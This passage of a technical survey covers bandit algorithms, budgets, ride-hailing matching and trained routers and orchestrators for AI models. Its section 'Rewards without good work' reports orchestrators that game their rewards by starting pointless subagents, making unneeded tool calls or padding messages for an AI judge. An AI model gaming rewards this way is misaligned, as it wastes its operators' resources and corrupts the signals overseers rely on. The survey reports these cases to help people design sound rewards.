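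If the delegator does not know how much the workers differ in ability, it can choose the number of trials, N, to limit its worst-case loss. It loses at most about N during the trials. Afterward, it is unlikely to choose a worker whose success probability is more than about √(log T / N) below the best worker's, so it loses at most about T × √(log T / N) on the remaining subtasks. These two bounds are equal when N is about T^(2/3), ignoring the logarithm, so regret is also of order T^(2/3).

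### Rules that adapt to the results

A fixed trial phase wastes subtasks when one worker is obviously worse, and stops too early when two are close. The rule *UCB1*, short for upper confidence bound, lets the results determine how much testing each worker gets:

1. Give each worker one subtask.
2. For each worker, add a bonus of √(2 log T / n) to its success rate so far, where n is the number of subtasks it has done.
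3. Give the next subtask to the worker with the highest total, record the result and return to step 2.

Suppose the delegator gives each subtask to the worker with the highest total of observed success rate plus an allowance for uncertainty. A worker can have a high total because it does well or because the delegator has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to use it. Slivkins shows that, except in very unlikely runs of luck, a worker whose success probability is Δ below the best gets at most about 8 log T / Δ² of the T subtasks. With 100,000 subtasks and a gap of 0.2, that is at most about 2,300 subtasks and 460 lost successes.

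*Thompson sampling* uses chance instead of a bonus:

1. Start with a beta prior for each worker.
2. Draw one random success probability from each worker's current distribution.
3. Give the subtask to the worker with the highest draw, update that worker's distribution with the result and return to step 2.

Thompson sampling gives each worker the next subtask with a probability equal to the chance that the worker is the best, given the results so far. Suppose the better worker has succeeded in four of five attempts and the weaker in five of five, and both started with a Beta(1, 1) prior. A delegator that follows the success rates would choose the weaker worker, but Thompson sampling still gives the better one a 23% chance of getting the next subtask.

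*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gives the same worst-case rate for both rules, √(K × T × log T), which is close to the best possible. When the number of subtasks, T, grows a hundredfold, T^(2/3) grows about 22-fold and √T grows tenfold. If the gap between the workers is fixed, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Agrawal and Goyal first proved this for Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011).

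These rates describe long runs, and UCB1 can do badly in short ones. With 200 subtasks, its bonus after ten attempts is 1.03, far more than the difference between the two workers' success rates. If those rates stayed near 0.9 and 0.7, the weaker worker would get about 50 of the 200 subtasks, and regret would be about 10, worse than with 20 trials each. A bonus of √(1/n) would cut the weaker worker's share to about 14 subtasks. But *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) shows that any rule with such a small bonus has some chance of permanently abandoning the better worker, so its regret eventually grows in proportion to T. A smaller bonus suits a short project, but a permanent system needs one that keeps growing, even if slowly, for workers it isn't using.

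### Who pays for the trials?

In a large company, different people may hire contractors for their own projects and share a record of the results. Someone with a single job has no reason to test an unfamiliar contractor for the benefit of later projects, but someone with several jobs has some reason to, because a good result on the first job helps with the others.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) prove in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* that this is not enough. In their model, each person makes a few choices in a row and then leaves, and each use of a worker has a small cost. There is always some chance that everyone gives up on the better of two workers after a limited number of attempts, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of jobs. This holds whether people care about their total, best or worst result. The company therefore has to require some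 trials or pay for them.

### Subtasks that differ

When ability depends on the subtask, the delegator must learn which worker suits which kind. Using a separate bandit for each kind is simple, but learning is slow. If the 200 subtasks in the example are of four kinds, 50 of each, trying each worker five times on each kind loses about 11 successes in total. That is roughly twice the loss from trying each worker 20 times when all the subtasks are alike.

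A *contextual bandit* uses a description of each subtask so that results on one can inform estimates for another. LinUCB, a common rule, gives each worker a weight for each feature of the subtask and predicts success from the weighted sum. It then adds a bonus, which is large when the worker has done few subtasks with similar features. So a worker with a long record on animation can still get a trial on still images. The prediction is poor if success does not depend on a weighted sum of the features, so *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) uses a neural network instead.

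### Budgets

A *bandit with knapsacks* is a bandit problem in which each attempt also uses up a limited resource. The best plan may then be to split the work among workers. Suppose the film company has 100 batches and 17,500 to spend on them, and unspent money has no other use. Worker 2 alone would complete 90 batches on average, and worker 3 could attempt only 87. Giving 50 batches to each uses the whole budget and completes 95 on average. While the company is still learning how likely each worker is to complete a batch, every trial also reduces what it can spend later.

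*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) studies AI models that share a total budget over a known number of tasks. The router receives each attempt's pass-or-fail result before it chooses again, so after a failure it can pay for another attempt or abandon the task and save the money.

A service that receives requests indefinitely has no total to divide up. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, instead sets a ceiling on the average cost per request. The router gives each model a score equal to its predicted quality, plus a bonus for uncertainty, minus a penalty for its price. After each request, the penalty's weight changes by

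0.05 × (recent average cost / ceiling − 1).

If recent spending is twice the ceiling, the weight on cost rises by 0.05 per request, which makes expensive models less likely to be chosen. When spending falls below the ceiling, the weight falls too. This controls the average cost per request, but a sudden rise in traffic can still produce a large total bill.

### Learning when suitable work is scarce

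Trying out one worker can also use up jobs that another needs. *Matching while Learning* (Johari, Kamble and Kanoria, 2016) models a platform where workers arrive, do one job at a time for N periods, and leave. The platform knows how well each type of worker does each kind of job, but not which type a new worker is. Each kind of job is in limited supply.

Their example has experts, who do well at easy and hard jobs, and novices, who do well only at easy ones. Suppose there are 50 of each, with 70 easy jobs and plenty of hard ones. Experts succeed at 90% of easy jobs and 80% of hard ones, while novices succeed at 80% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones. The best plan gives easy jobs to all the novices and 20 experts. One more easy job would let another expert switch from a hard job, raising the expected number of successes by 0.1. This gain is the *shadow price* of an easy job. Once it is subtracted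 from the success rates on easy jobs, an expert is worth 0.8 on either kind of job, and a novice is worth 0.7 on easy jobs and 0.2 on hard ones.

These prices show which mistakes matter. Mistaking an expert for a novice costs nothing, as long as it does not happen too often, because some experts have to do easy jobs anyway. Mistaking a novice for an expert loses 0.5 on every job. Johari and colleagues therefore learn about each worker in three stages:

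1. **Guess.** Assign jobs at random until one type is clearly the most likely.
2. **Confirm.** Choose the jobs that best distinguish that type from the ones it would be costly to confuse it with, at the smallest loss per unit of information. Stop when the odds against each such confusion reach N to 1.
3. **Use.** Assign the jobs that are best for that type after subtracting the shadow prices, dividing workers among equally good kinds of job so that no kind runs out.

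The average loss per job is about C × log N / N, where C depends on the market. No method can do better when C is positive. C is positive if a worker's best job reveals nothing about another skill that would change the assignment. For example, a designer's graphic design work never shows whether they can also program. If C is zero, the loss is at most of order log log N / N.

In simulations with 10 to 40 jobs per worker, a practical version that set prices based on the queues of waiting jobs clearly outperformed Thompson sampling with the same prices. Thompson sampling kept experimenting after the information had stopped being useful. But the model assumes that workers have no interests of their own, and the platform needs good data on earlier workers to know what the types are.

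### Late, missing and outdated results

If the company awards 50 batches before seeing any results, a rule with fixed scores gives all 50 to one contractor. Thompson sampling makes new draws for each batch, which spreads the work, and Agrawal and Goyal list low regret when results are delayed among its advantages. With any rule, the delegator has to record what it knew about the subtask when awarding it so that it can use the result later.

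Some results are never checked because checking is expensive. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) considers a router that can request only a limited number of checks. Its results scale similarly to an earlier regret bound of T × √(log K / m), where each of the m checks reveals how every model did. Under that bound, halving the regret requires four times as many checks. In the experiments, choosing carefully which results to check led to lower regret than checking each prompt as it came up, though checking everything was best.

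Workers also change, as when a developer updates an AI model without announcing it. Suppose worker 2 has done 1,000 batches with a success rate of 0.9, and its true success probability then drops to 0.6. It will do about 286 more batches before its overall success rate falls below 0.83, where worker 3 becomes the better choice. The company loses 70 on each of those batches, about 20,000 in total.

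The delegator can avoid this by giving old results less weight. If each result's weight shrinks by 2% with every new batch, the estimate falls below 0.83 after about 13 batches. But the estimate then never settles. Even if worker 2 stayed at 0.9, its estimate would vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 and would occasionally fall below 0.83 by chance. Taberner-Miller uses a slower rate of 0.3% per request, so a result keeps 37% of its weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000.

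### When workers have their own interests

A self-interested worker's bid affects how often the delegator tries that worker, and therefore what the delegator learns. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies this effect in online advertising. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it, but nobody knows how often users will click on its advertisement. The advertisers bid once, the mechanism chooses an advertisement in each of T rounds, and the advertisers pay at the end.

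Without strategic bidding, regret can be of order √T. Babaioff and colleagues prove that regret is at least of order T^(2/3) if the mechanism makes no random choices and honest bidding must be the best strategy for any bids and any pattern of clicks. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds would be at least 10,000 instead of 1,000.

The reason is that a truthful payment depends on what an advertiser would have received if it had bid less. With a lower bid, the mechanism might have shown a rival's advertisement in some early rounds, and the rival's clicks would have influenced later ones. The mechanism never observed those clicks, so it cannot calculate the payment. It can avoid the problem only if bids don't affect the rounds it learns from, which means going back to a fixed trial phase and then choosing based on the bids and the trial results. This achieves the T^(2/3) rate. The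 same problem arises with contractors who report their costs, if the company uses those reports to decide whom to try.

The proof covers two advertisers. Extending it to more requires assuming that one advertiser's bid cannot move a round from one rival to another. *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) reports a much lower regret rate, which is possible if the delegator gives up the guarantee for workers whose difference is below a certain size. A fixed phase of about log T trials per worker is then enough.

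Random choices remove most of the gap. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, start with any rule under which a higher bid never reduces an advertiser's share. With a small probability, the mechanism replaces a bid with a random lower one, and it uses these cases to set payments that are right on average. Regret returns to order √T, and an honest participant never loses by taking part. However, payments vary widely because bids are rarely altered and the mechanism compensates with large rebates. Smaller rebates require altering bids more often, which leads to worse choices. A small contractor might reasonably prefer the fixed trial phase.

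### Experiments with AI models

Most experiments with online routers replay recorded answers. Researchers run every model on every prompt in advance, then show the router only the score of the model it chooses. *OrcaRouter* (2026) does this with ten models, but first trains the router on prompts with every model's score shown. Starting with such data spares real users the router's worst early choices.

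Taberner-Miller's test used 1,824 prompts and three models that have since been superseded. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer from 0 to 1.

| Choice | Average quality | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Always Llama-3.1-8B | 0.793 | $0.00003 |
| Always Mistral-Large | 0.923 | $0.00053 |
| Always Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.932 | $0.015 |
| Router with a low budget | about 0.86 | $0.00023 |
| Router with no effective ceiling | 0.928 | not stated |

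The low-budget router achieves 92% of Gemini's quality at 2% of its cost, but most of that saving comes from price differences between the models. Randomly mixing Llama and Mistral at the same average cost would score about 0.85, so learning which model to send each prompt to added only about 0.01. Without an effective spending ceiling, the router scored slightly less than Gemini alone. A *hindsight oracle*, which chooses using every model's actual score, would have reached 0.963, so better choices could have improved the router's score.

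The router was more useful when conditions changed. When Gemini's price fell almost to zero, quality under the tightest budget rose by 0.071 because Gemini now fit within the budget. After the price went back up, average spending returned to within 5% of the limit, while a version that learned without the adaptive price penalty spent up to 5.5 times its limit. In another test, Mistral's quality fell by about 18% with no change in price. Under a moderate budget, the router cut Mistral's share from 71% to 50%, but 608 prompts after Mistral recovered, its share was only 54%.

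Other experiments test ways to get more information from each result. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) estimates how the models that were not chosen would have scored. On three collections of recorded answers, this method was more accurate at similar cost than LinUCB and a version of Thompson sampling, as well as a rule that usually picks the model with the best results so far but sometimes chooses at random. Routers given every model's real score still did better. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains a single router for users with different priorities. Each user sets weights for quality and cost, and the router learns from scores that use those weights, so it does not need retraining when priorities change.

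### Lucky starts, newcomers and biased judges

The clearest case of locking on to a lucky worker occurs when the delegator tries each worker once and then always picks the one with the higher success rate. If the better worker fails its first subtask and the weaker one succeeds, the better worker's rate stays at zero and it never gets another subtask. With success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, this happens 7% of the time. The neglected worker appears in the records with very few attempts, all of them early. A low success rate based on three attempts is a reason to give that worker more trials, even if the current favourite is doing well.

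Newcomers can be shut out of work without ever failing a task. Suppose the regular contractor succeeds 85% of the time, and the company's prior for a new one is Beta(7, 3), which averages 0.7. The newcomer has a 14% chance of being better than the regular, but a company that compares averages will always pick the regular and never find out. Adding a bonus for uncertainty helps only if it is large enough to outweigh the 0.15 difference in averages.

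Taberner-Miller found that the bonus could be too small, and so gave each new model 20 requests unconditionally. The router adopted a good, cheap newcomer in all 80 runs, within about 142 requests, and rejected a bad newcomer in every run. Twenty trials can still mislead when the results are pass or fail. A newcomer that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of fewer than 16 successes, which would make it look worse than a regular that succeeds 80% of the time.

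Reputation scores can make the problem worse. In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assign tasks according to each agent's reputation, skills and workload, and update its reputation and skills after each task. Over 50 simulated rounds, the agents began to specialise. All of them were based on GPT-4, so some of this specialisation may have come from the scoring rule, which gives an agent more of the kind of work it happened to do well early on.

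A biased judge is harder to notice, because more data makes the delegator more confident in the wrong worker. Suppose a judge accepts all good work, 10% of the better worker's failures, and 80% of the weaker worker's failures because they are well presented. The weaker worker then passes 94% of the time and the better one 91%. A good bandit rule will learn to choose the weaker worker, losing 0.2 successes on average on almost every subtask from then on.

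In Taberner-Miller's experiment, communication quality made up 30% of the judge's score, so a fluent wrong answer could earn credit. Taberner-Miller chose DeepSeek-R1 as the judge because it separated the models most clearly, which makes learning faster but does not show that its scores are right. Choices based on its scores also earned at least 97% of what the best choices would have earned from other AI judges, but those judges may share its biases.

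The delegator can detect the bias by carefully checking a random sample of each worker's *accepted* results. In the example, about a quarter of the weaker worker's accepted results are really failures, so checking ten of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

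## Dispatch policies trained from data

A delegator with a long record of results can train a dispatch policy instead of writing the rules by hand or asking workers for bids. Training adjusts the policy's parameters until its choices lead to good results on past or practice subtasks. Ride-hailing companies have done this on a large scale, with drivers as the workers and trips as the subtasks.

### Matching drivers to riders

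Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting riders and the free drivers, gives every plausible pairing a score, and solves the assignment problem for those scores. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how the company changed the scores to count what a driver can earn after the trip. The new score is

r + (1 − p) × (γ^d × V(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the expected fare and p is the chance that someone cancels. V(s) is what an average driver at the current place and time goes on to earn in the next few hours, and V(s′) is the same figure for the destination. The trip takes time d, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later earnings count for less.

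Suppose nobody cancels and γ is 1. Driver A is in the city centre, where V is 160, and driver B is in a quiet area, where V is 130. One rider wants to go to a suburb for a fare of 30, and another wants to go to the airport for 22. Driver B is further from both riders and would reach the airport after the evening rush, so V(s′) is lower for B.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 30 + 140 − 160 = 10 | 30 + 138 − 130 = 38 |
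| Airport | 22 + 165 − 160 = 27 | 22 + 150 − 130 = 42 |

The best assignment sends A to the airport and B to the suburb, for a total score of 65 instead of 52. The fares total 52 under either assignment, so they give no basis for choosing between them. If only A were free, A would go to the suburb based on fares but to the airport based on scores.

Lyft learns the values from the trips. After each match, V(s) moves a small fraction of the way towards the fare plus the value of the destination. If that fraction is one tenth, A's trip to the airport raises the value of the city centre from 160 to 162.7. When a driver waits without a match, the value falls slightly. Some places have few trips, so Lyft calculates each value as a weighted sum of entries that many trips share, for the area, the time and the type of vehicle.

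Lyft tested the new scores in 2021 by switching them on and off for whole regions. The scores reduced the number of requests that found no driver by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%. Azagirre and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after each switch, because the new scores can move drivers to better places only by giving them trips that end there.

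The Chinese company DiDi used the same approach earlier, and *RideGym* (2026) credits a DiDi team with first applying it on a large scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that one version ran in more than twenty cities. A later version, described in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), updates its values from live trips without training on old data. In live tests it raised drivers' total income and the share of trips completed in larger cities. The survey puts the reliably measured gains at about one percent, which is small because DiDi's matching was already good.

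### Learning the whole assignment

In these systems, the scores are learned, but a standard algorithm still makes the assignment. Many researchers have instead treated each vehicle as a separate learner, because the number of possible joint assignments is enormous. *RideGym* notes that independent learners coordinate poorly and that each faces conditions that change as the others learn. *Triple-BERT* (Zhao and Li, 2025) returns to a single central learner, which breaks the joint decision into a probability for each driver. Zhao and Li tested it on Manhattan trip data.

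DiDi has since replaced the scoring and the matching with one model. The company previously predicted whether a driver would accept and whether either side would cancel, combined the predictions using a hand-written formula, and then solved the assignment problem. Better predictions did not always lead to a better assignment. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the new model, which reads all the riders and drivers at once and picks one pairing. It then removes every other pairing that involves the same rider or driver, rescores the rest and picks again. It learns from completed trips and from records of acceptances and cancellations.

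In two weeks of live tests in three cities, GenMatch raised the completion rate by 3.9% and total fares by 3.0% compared with the old system. About half of these gains came from better predictions, since feeding the new model's predictions into the old formula and matching algorithm raised completions by 1.9% and fares by 1.5%. That version also cut pickup times by 4.9%, compared with 1.8% for the full model, so a company that cares most about waiting times might prefer it.

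The older learning methods did worse than the existing system in DiDi's simulations. Two multi-agent methods lowered the completion rate by 0.7% to 2.5%, and the 2022 method by about 0.5% to 0.7%. The simulations replay old requests and measure results over a week, so they may not capture every long-term benefit of moving drivers around a real city.

### How routers choose an AI model

A ride-hailing company never learns how a different driver would have handled the same trip. A developer of AI models can run every model on the same query, which produces a complete table of results. In this invented example, 1 means a correct answer:

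| Past query | Small model | Coding model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list in Python | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fix a program that freezes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed up a database search | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solve a geometry problem | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translate a letter | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A router uses such a table to pick a model for a new query. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes several designs.

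A *nearest-neighbour* router finds the past queries most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. To measure similarity, it converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the new query is about a fault in a database program, the three coding queries are probably the closest. The coding model answered all three correctly, the large model two and the small model one, so the router picks the coding model, although the large model has the best overall record. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) argues that this simple method can beat complex trained routers.

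A *clustering* router sorts the past queries into groups in advance and records each model's success rate in each group. At run time, it needs only these success rates. However, a group may combine queries that look alike but need different models. With either design, the developer can add a new model by running it on the past queries, without retraining anything.

A *classifier* learns to predict from the query's text which model will succeed. It can pick up patterns that similarity misses, such as a short question that needs a long calculation. But its outputs correspond to particular models, so adding a model usually requires retraining the classifier.

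A *preference-based* router learns from people's choices between two models' answers. This suits queries with no single correct answer, such as a request for a poem. One common version gives each model a score for the query. The gap between two models' scores determines the chance that people prefer one model's answer to the other's, by the same formula that the Rasch model applies to ability and difficulty. Because the router learns what people like, it may favor confident answers over correct ones.

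All these designs can take price into account by choosing the model with the highest value of

predicted success − λ × price.

The *cost weight*, λ, sets how much success the delegator will give up to save money. If λ is 1 divided by the value of a correct answer, the formula ranks models by expected surplus. Suppose one model has a predicted success of 0.80 and costs 1 cent, and another has 0.90 and costs 5 cents. The expensive model is better only if a correct answer is worth more than 40 cents. Like Agora's β, a single λ doesn't account for differences in value between queries, so the delegator should lower it for important ones.

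Wu and Lu tested a nearest-neighbour router on six open models. It evaluates each model once on a fixed set of test tasks, called probes, and predicts success on a new task from the results on similar probes. It gives less weight to probes that nearly repeat one another. The router's choices succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for always using the best model and 59.4% for choosing at random. When the probes included nothing from the same source as the new tasks, its lead over the best model shrank to 0.2 percentage points. Perfect choices would have succeeded far more often, because the models succeeded on different tasks, but the router could not predict most of these differences. This fits the earlier result that none of the trained routers in SALE's tests beat the largest model.

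### Routers in commercial products

The best-known commercial router, released with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, sent each ChatGPT message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said the router kept learning from when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to the reasoning model on its free and cheapest paid plans, so those users got the fast model unless they chose the reasoning model themselves.

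Coding and research products have moved from choosing one model per message to dividing a job among several agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys what companies have published about this. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to manage up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, and its successor, K2.6, handles up to 300 over 4,000 steps, according to the company. In their public documents for Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose whether they trained their models specifically to delegate.

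### Training an orchestrator

An *orchestrator* is an AI model that splits a job, assigns the parts to other models and combines the results. Unlike a router, which makes one choice, an orchestrator makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next. Orchestrators are therefore well suited to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that lead to a high reward.

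The *state* is the information available to the orchestrator at a given point: the job, the results so far, and any description of the workers. The orchestrator's possible *actions* are to split the job further, give a subtask to a worker, or stop and return an answer. The *reward* usually combines the quality of the final answer with the cost of the work. Training changes the orchestrator but not the workers.

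In *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a correct final answer earns a reward between 0.9 and 1, with cheaper runs earning more. A wrong answer earns at most 0.1, given for a plan in the right format. Even the most expensive correct answer therefore scores far more than any wrong one, so the orchestrator cannot raise its reward by accepting a wrong answer to cut costs.

### Which assignment deserves the credit?

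It is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which decisions were good. Suppose the film company trains an orchestrator that gives the images to worker 2 and the soundtrack to a careless studio. The images are fine, but the soundtrack is unusable, so the film earns nothing. Training then lowers the probability of both assignments, although only the soundtrack assignment was a mistake.

A common training method, GRPO, runs the orchestrator several times on the same job and compares each run's reward with the average. If two of eight runs succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. Before rescaling, every decision in a successful run gets a credit of 0.75 and every decision in a failed run gets −0.25, regardless of whether that decision helped. The resulting errors average out over many runs, but Zhang warns that this becomes harder as runs get longer.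 Most academic methods in the survey train on runs of up to about 100 decisions, while Kimi's published figures imply thousands.

One solution is to hold some decisions fixed and vary the others. Wu and Lu's system, DeOrch, tries several ways of splitting each job and then several ways of staffing each split. Here is a small example with two of each, where 1 is a success:

| | One worker | Worker and reviewer | Average |
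|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second split | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the four runs is 0.25, so the first split gets a credit of 0.25 and the second gets −0.25. Within the first split, adding a reviewer gets 0.5 and using one worker gets −0.5. Within the second, both ways of staffing get 0 because their results were the same. Ordinary GRPO would have penalised the first split in the run where a lone worker failed.

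*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for longer jobs. Its orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks for it, sees the results and sets the next goal. During training, the system returns to randomly chosen points in a run, makes a different decision and plays out the rest again. The reward for a decision also depends on how many runs support it. A decision that succeeds in its only run gets 0.83, while one that succeeds in all four of its runs gets 0.996.

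These methods assign credit to the orchestrator's decisions. To divide credit among the workers, some researchers use the Shapley value, which is a worker's average contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. Suppose worker A alone succeeds 50% of the time, worker B alone 30%, and both together 90%. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.55. B's credit is 0.35. A worker who contributes nothing gets no credit, even if the team succeeds. However, the number of possible teams doubles with each added worker, so large pools require approximations.

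Assigning credit more finely seems to give modest but fairly consistent gains. It added 2.3 percentage points to DeOrch's average score, and E³-Orch scored 3.5 to 4.2 points higher with its branching runs than with ordinary ones. In Uno-Orchestra, imitating good examples raised the score from 48.1% to 61.3%, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 74.5%. Two refinements to credit assignment brought it to 77.0%, and the second also cut the cost per query from $0.17 to $0.10.

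### Five orchestrators compared

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian et al., 2025) introduced Puppeteer, the oldest of the five systems here. Its central controller is trained by reinforcement learning to choose which agent acts next. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu et al., 2026) describes AOrchestra, which creates a new worker for every subtask by choosing its instructions, background information, tools and model. Its orchestrator learns by imitation or from repeated edits to its prompt rather than by reinforcement learning.

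Uno-Orchestra produces the plan and the choice of workers in one output. E³-Orch also does both, but only for the next intermediate goal. DeOrch separates planning from choosing workers. Its planner splits the job without any information about the workers, then receives an anonymized summary of how well the available workers suit each subtask. The planner decides how many workers to use and how they should collaborate, and a separate program picks them using the probe results.

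| System | Training | Workers | Main result | Workers not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppeteer | Reinforcement learning | Two profiles, in E³-Orch's tests | 39.4% average on seven benchmarks | Not part of those tests |
| AOrchestra | Imitation of 2,000 runs, or prompt editing | One model, or a mixture | Imitation raised GAIA score from 57.0% to 68.5% | Different agent programs worked with an untrained orchestrator |
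| Uno-Orchestra | Imitation of 61,201 runs, then reinforcement learning | Nine commercial models | 77.0% average on 13 benchmarks | Names hidden in training, which should help |
| E³-Orch | Reinforcement learning on about 7,000 tasks | Two profiles | 45.4% average on seven benchmarks | Performance rose when a third worker joined |
| DeOrch | Reinforcement learning | Six open models | 51.5% average on eight benchmarks | 50.2% with four new workers |

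The scores in the table are not comparable across systems because the benchmarks and workers differ. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, E³-Orch scores 20.5% with small workers and 45.7% with GPT-5-mini. Uno-Orchestra scores 82.0% with its nine commercial models. AOrchestra, untrained and using Gemini 3 Flash as both orchestrator and worker, scores 80.0%, higher than either of its trained versions.

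Comparisons within one study are fairer, although each comes from the developers of a competing system. Puppeteer averages 39.4% in E³-Orch's tests, where both systems use the same orchestrator model, workers and training settings. In Uno-Orchestra's tests, Puppeteer averages about 47% at $0.46 per query, AOrchestra about 63% at $0.99, and Uno-Orchestra 77.0% at $0.10. Part of Uno-Orchestra's saving comes from answering easy questions itself instead of delegating them.

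DeOrch's results suggest that splitting the job well matters more than elaborate teamwork. When Wu and Lu kept its learned way of splitting jobs but gave every subtask to a single worker, the average score was 50.4%, with 1.7 worker calls per job. The full system scored 1.1 points higher but used 5.4 calls per job. The best single worker, attempting whole jobs alone, scored 39.2%.

### When the pool of workers changes

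New AI models appear every few weeks, so an orchestrator that works only with familiar models soon becomes outdated. Wu and Lu replaced all six of DeOrch's workers with four new ones without retraining it. DeOrch scored 50.2%, compared with 47.5% for having every worker attempt the whole job and 40.8% for the best new worker alone. Conductor, a rival that learns to assign subtasks to particular workers, scored 40.9%, so most of what it had learned about choosing workers no longer helped.

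E³-Orch handles new workers through written profiles that list each worker's abilities, cost and tools. Its performance rose with a third worker added at test time, while MasRouter, a trained router in the same test, lost 7.8 to 9.0 points. However, this method depends on accurate profiles, and the earlier evidence on overconfident models suggests that workers should not write their own. DeOrch's probes measure ability directly, but they require running every new worker on the whole probe set.

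The evidence for the other systems is weaker. Ruan and colleagues showed that AOrchestra could use two different agent programs as workers, but both ran the same model, so the test provides little evidence about new models. Uno-Orchestra's training shuffles anonymous labels among the workers so that the orchestrator cannot rely on names. The paper also reports a test on a pool without the leading commercial models, but that test used a separate variant of the system.

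DeOrch can also keep learning about its workers after training, with a bandit method that treats the result of each whole job as evidence about the workers it used. Its average score rose from 51.3% to 52.9% after 15,000 jobs. The gain was slow partly because each result reflects the combined work of several workers.

### Speed, cost and opaque choices

A trained policy is fast because it needs no announcements or bids. Lyft's handles thousands of requests a minute. But the delegator has to pay for training in advance. Uno-Orchestra's reinforcement learning used 2,976 questions with eight runs each, so one pass through the questions takes about 23,800 runs. If each run cost $0.16, the cost per query after ordinary reinforcement learning, the workers' fees for that pass would be about $3,800. A delegator with a few hundred small subtasks would probably never recover that, but spread over millions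 of subtasks, it would add less than a cent to each.

It can be hard to find out why a trained policy made a particular choice. Azagirre and colleagues considered neural networks for Lyft's values but chose the weighted sum, partly because they judged neural networks not transparent enough to learn in real time in such an important part of the business. An early version of their method still recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases, because it ignored some complications of the real market. DiDi's GenMatch is harder to inspect, so the company keeps the old system running and switches back to it if GenMatch is late or produces an invalid assignment.

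A policy may also drift towards the strongest and most expensive workers. In one version of their system, Cui and colleagues let the orchestrator see the workers' names. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point in each subject area, but the cost per query rose from $0.16 to $0.82. A delegator should check for this drift by comparing the policy with always using the strongest worker, and by recording how often the policy chooses each worker. The drift is not inevitable. During E³-Orch's training, the cheap worker's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of maths problems, but fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks, where the stronger worker was more useful.

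### Rewards without good work

Reinforcement learning produces whatever behaviour earns the reward, including behaviour the delegator did not intend. Zhang describes several cases. An orchestrator rewarded for using workers in parallel may start many that do nothing useful, and one rewarded for successful tool calls may make unnecessary ones. If another AI model scores the workers' messages, those messages may grow longer because length earns partial credit. A judge from the same family as the policy can drift along with it, so that its scores no longer show whether the work is good.

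An orchestrator that has never delegated may not discover that delegation helps. When training Kimi K2.5, Moonshot therefore added two bonuses to the reward for the result, one for running subtasks in parallel and one for subagents that finish their work. Because an orchestrator can earn more of these bonuses by starting pointless subtasks, Moonshot reduced both to zero during training, so that only the result counted by the end.

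How the reward combines success with the number of worker calls also matters. Suppose success is worth 1 and each attempt subtracts 0.1. On a job with a 5% chance of success, trying earns −0.05 on average and giving up earns zero, so the orchestrator learns to give up. DeOrch avoids this by multiplying the result by a factor that shrinks with each worker call. A failed run earns zero however few calls it made, so the orchestrator cannot gain by failing quickly.

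That solution has a drawback for a delegator who pays for the attempts. Under both DeOrch's and Uno-Orchestra's rewards, even an expensive attempt with a 1% chance of success scores better than stopping. Giving up on the 5% job is right if the subtracted cost reflects the real cost of an attempt relative to the value of success. Zhang surveyed methods up to May 2026 and found none that explicitly trained an orchestrator when to stop. A delegator using such a policy therefore needs a separate spending limit, or a rule that leaves a subtask undone when its expected surplus is negative.

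## Retrying, duplicating and reassigning after failure

If the delegator can see that an attempt has failed, it can give the subtask to another worker. The option to reassign affects which worker it should choose first.

With a single attempt, the film company does best with worker 2, for an expected surplus of 120. If worker 2 fails, the images are still worth 300, and worker 3 can produce them for 200. Calling worker 3 in that case raises the expected surplus to

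0.9 × 300 − 150 + 0.1 × (300 − 200) = 130.

Starting with worker 3 yields 100, and starting with worker 1, then trying worker 2 and finally worker 3, yields 115.

### The order of attempts

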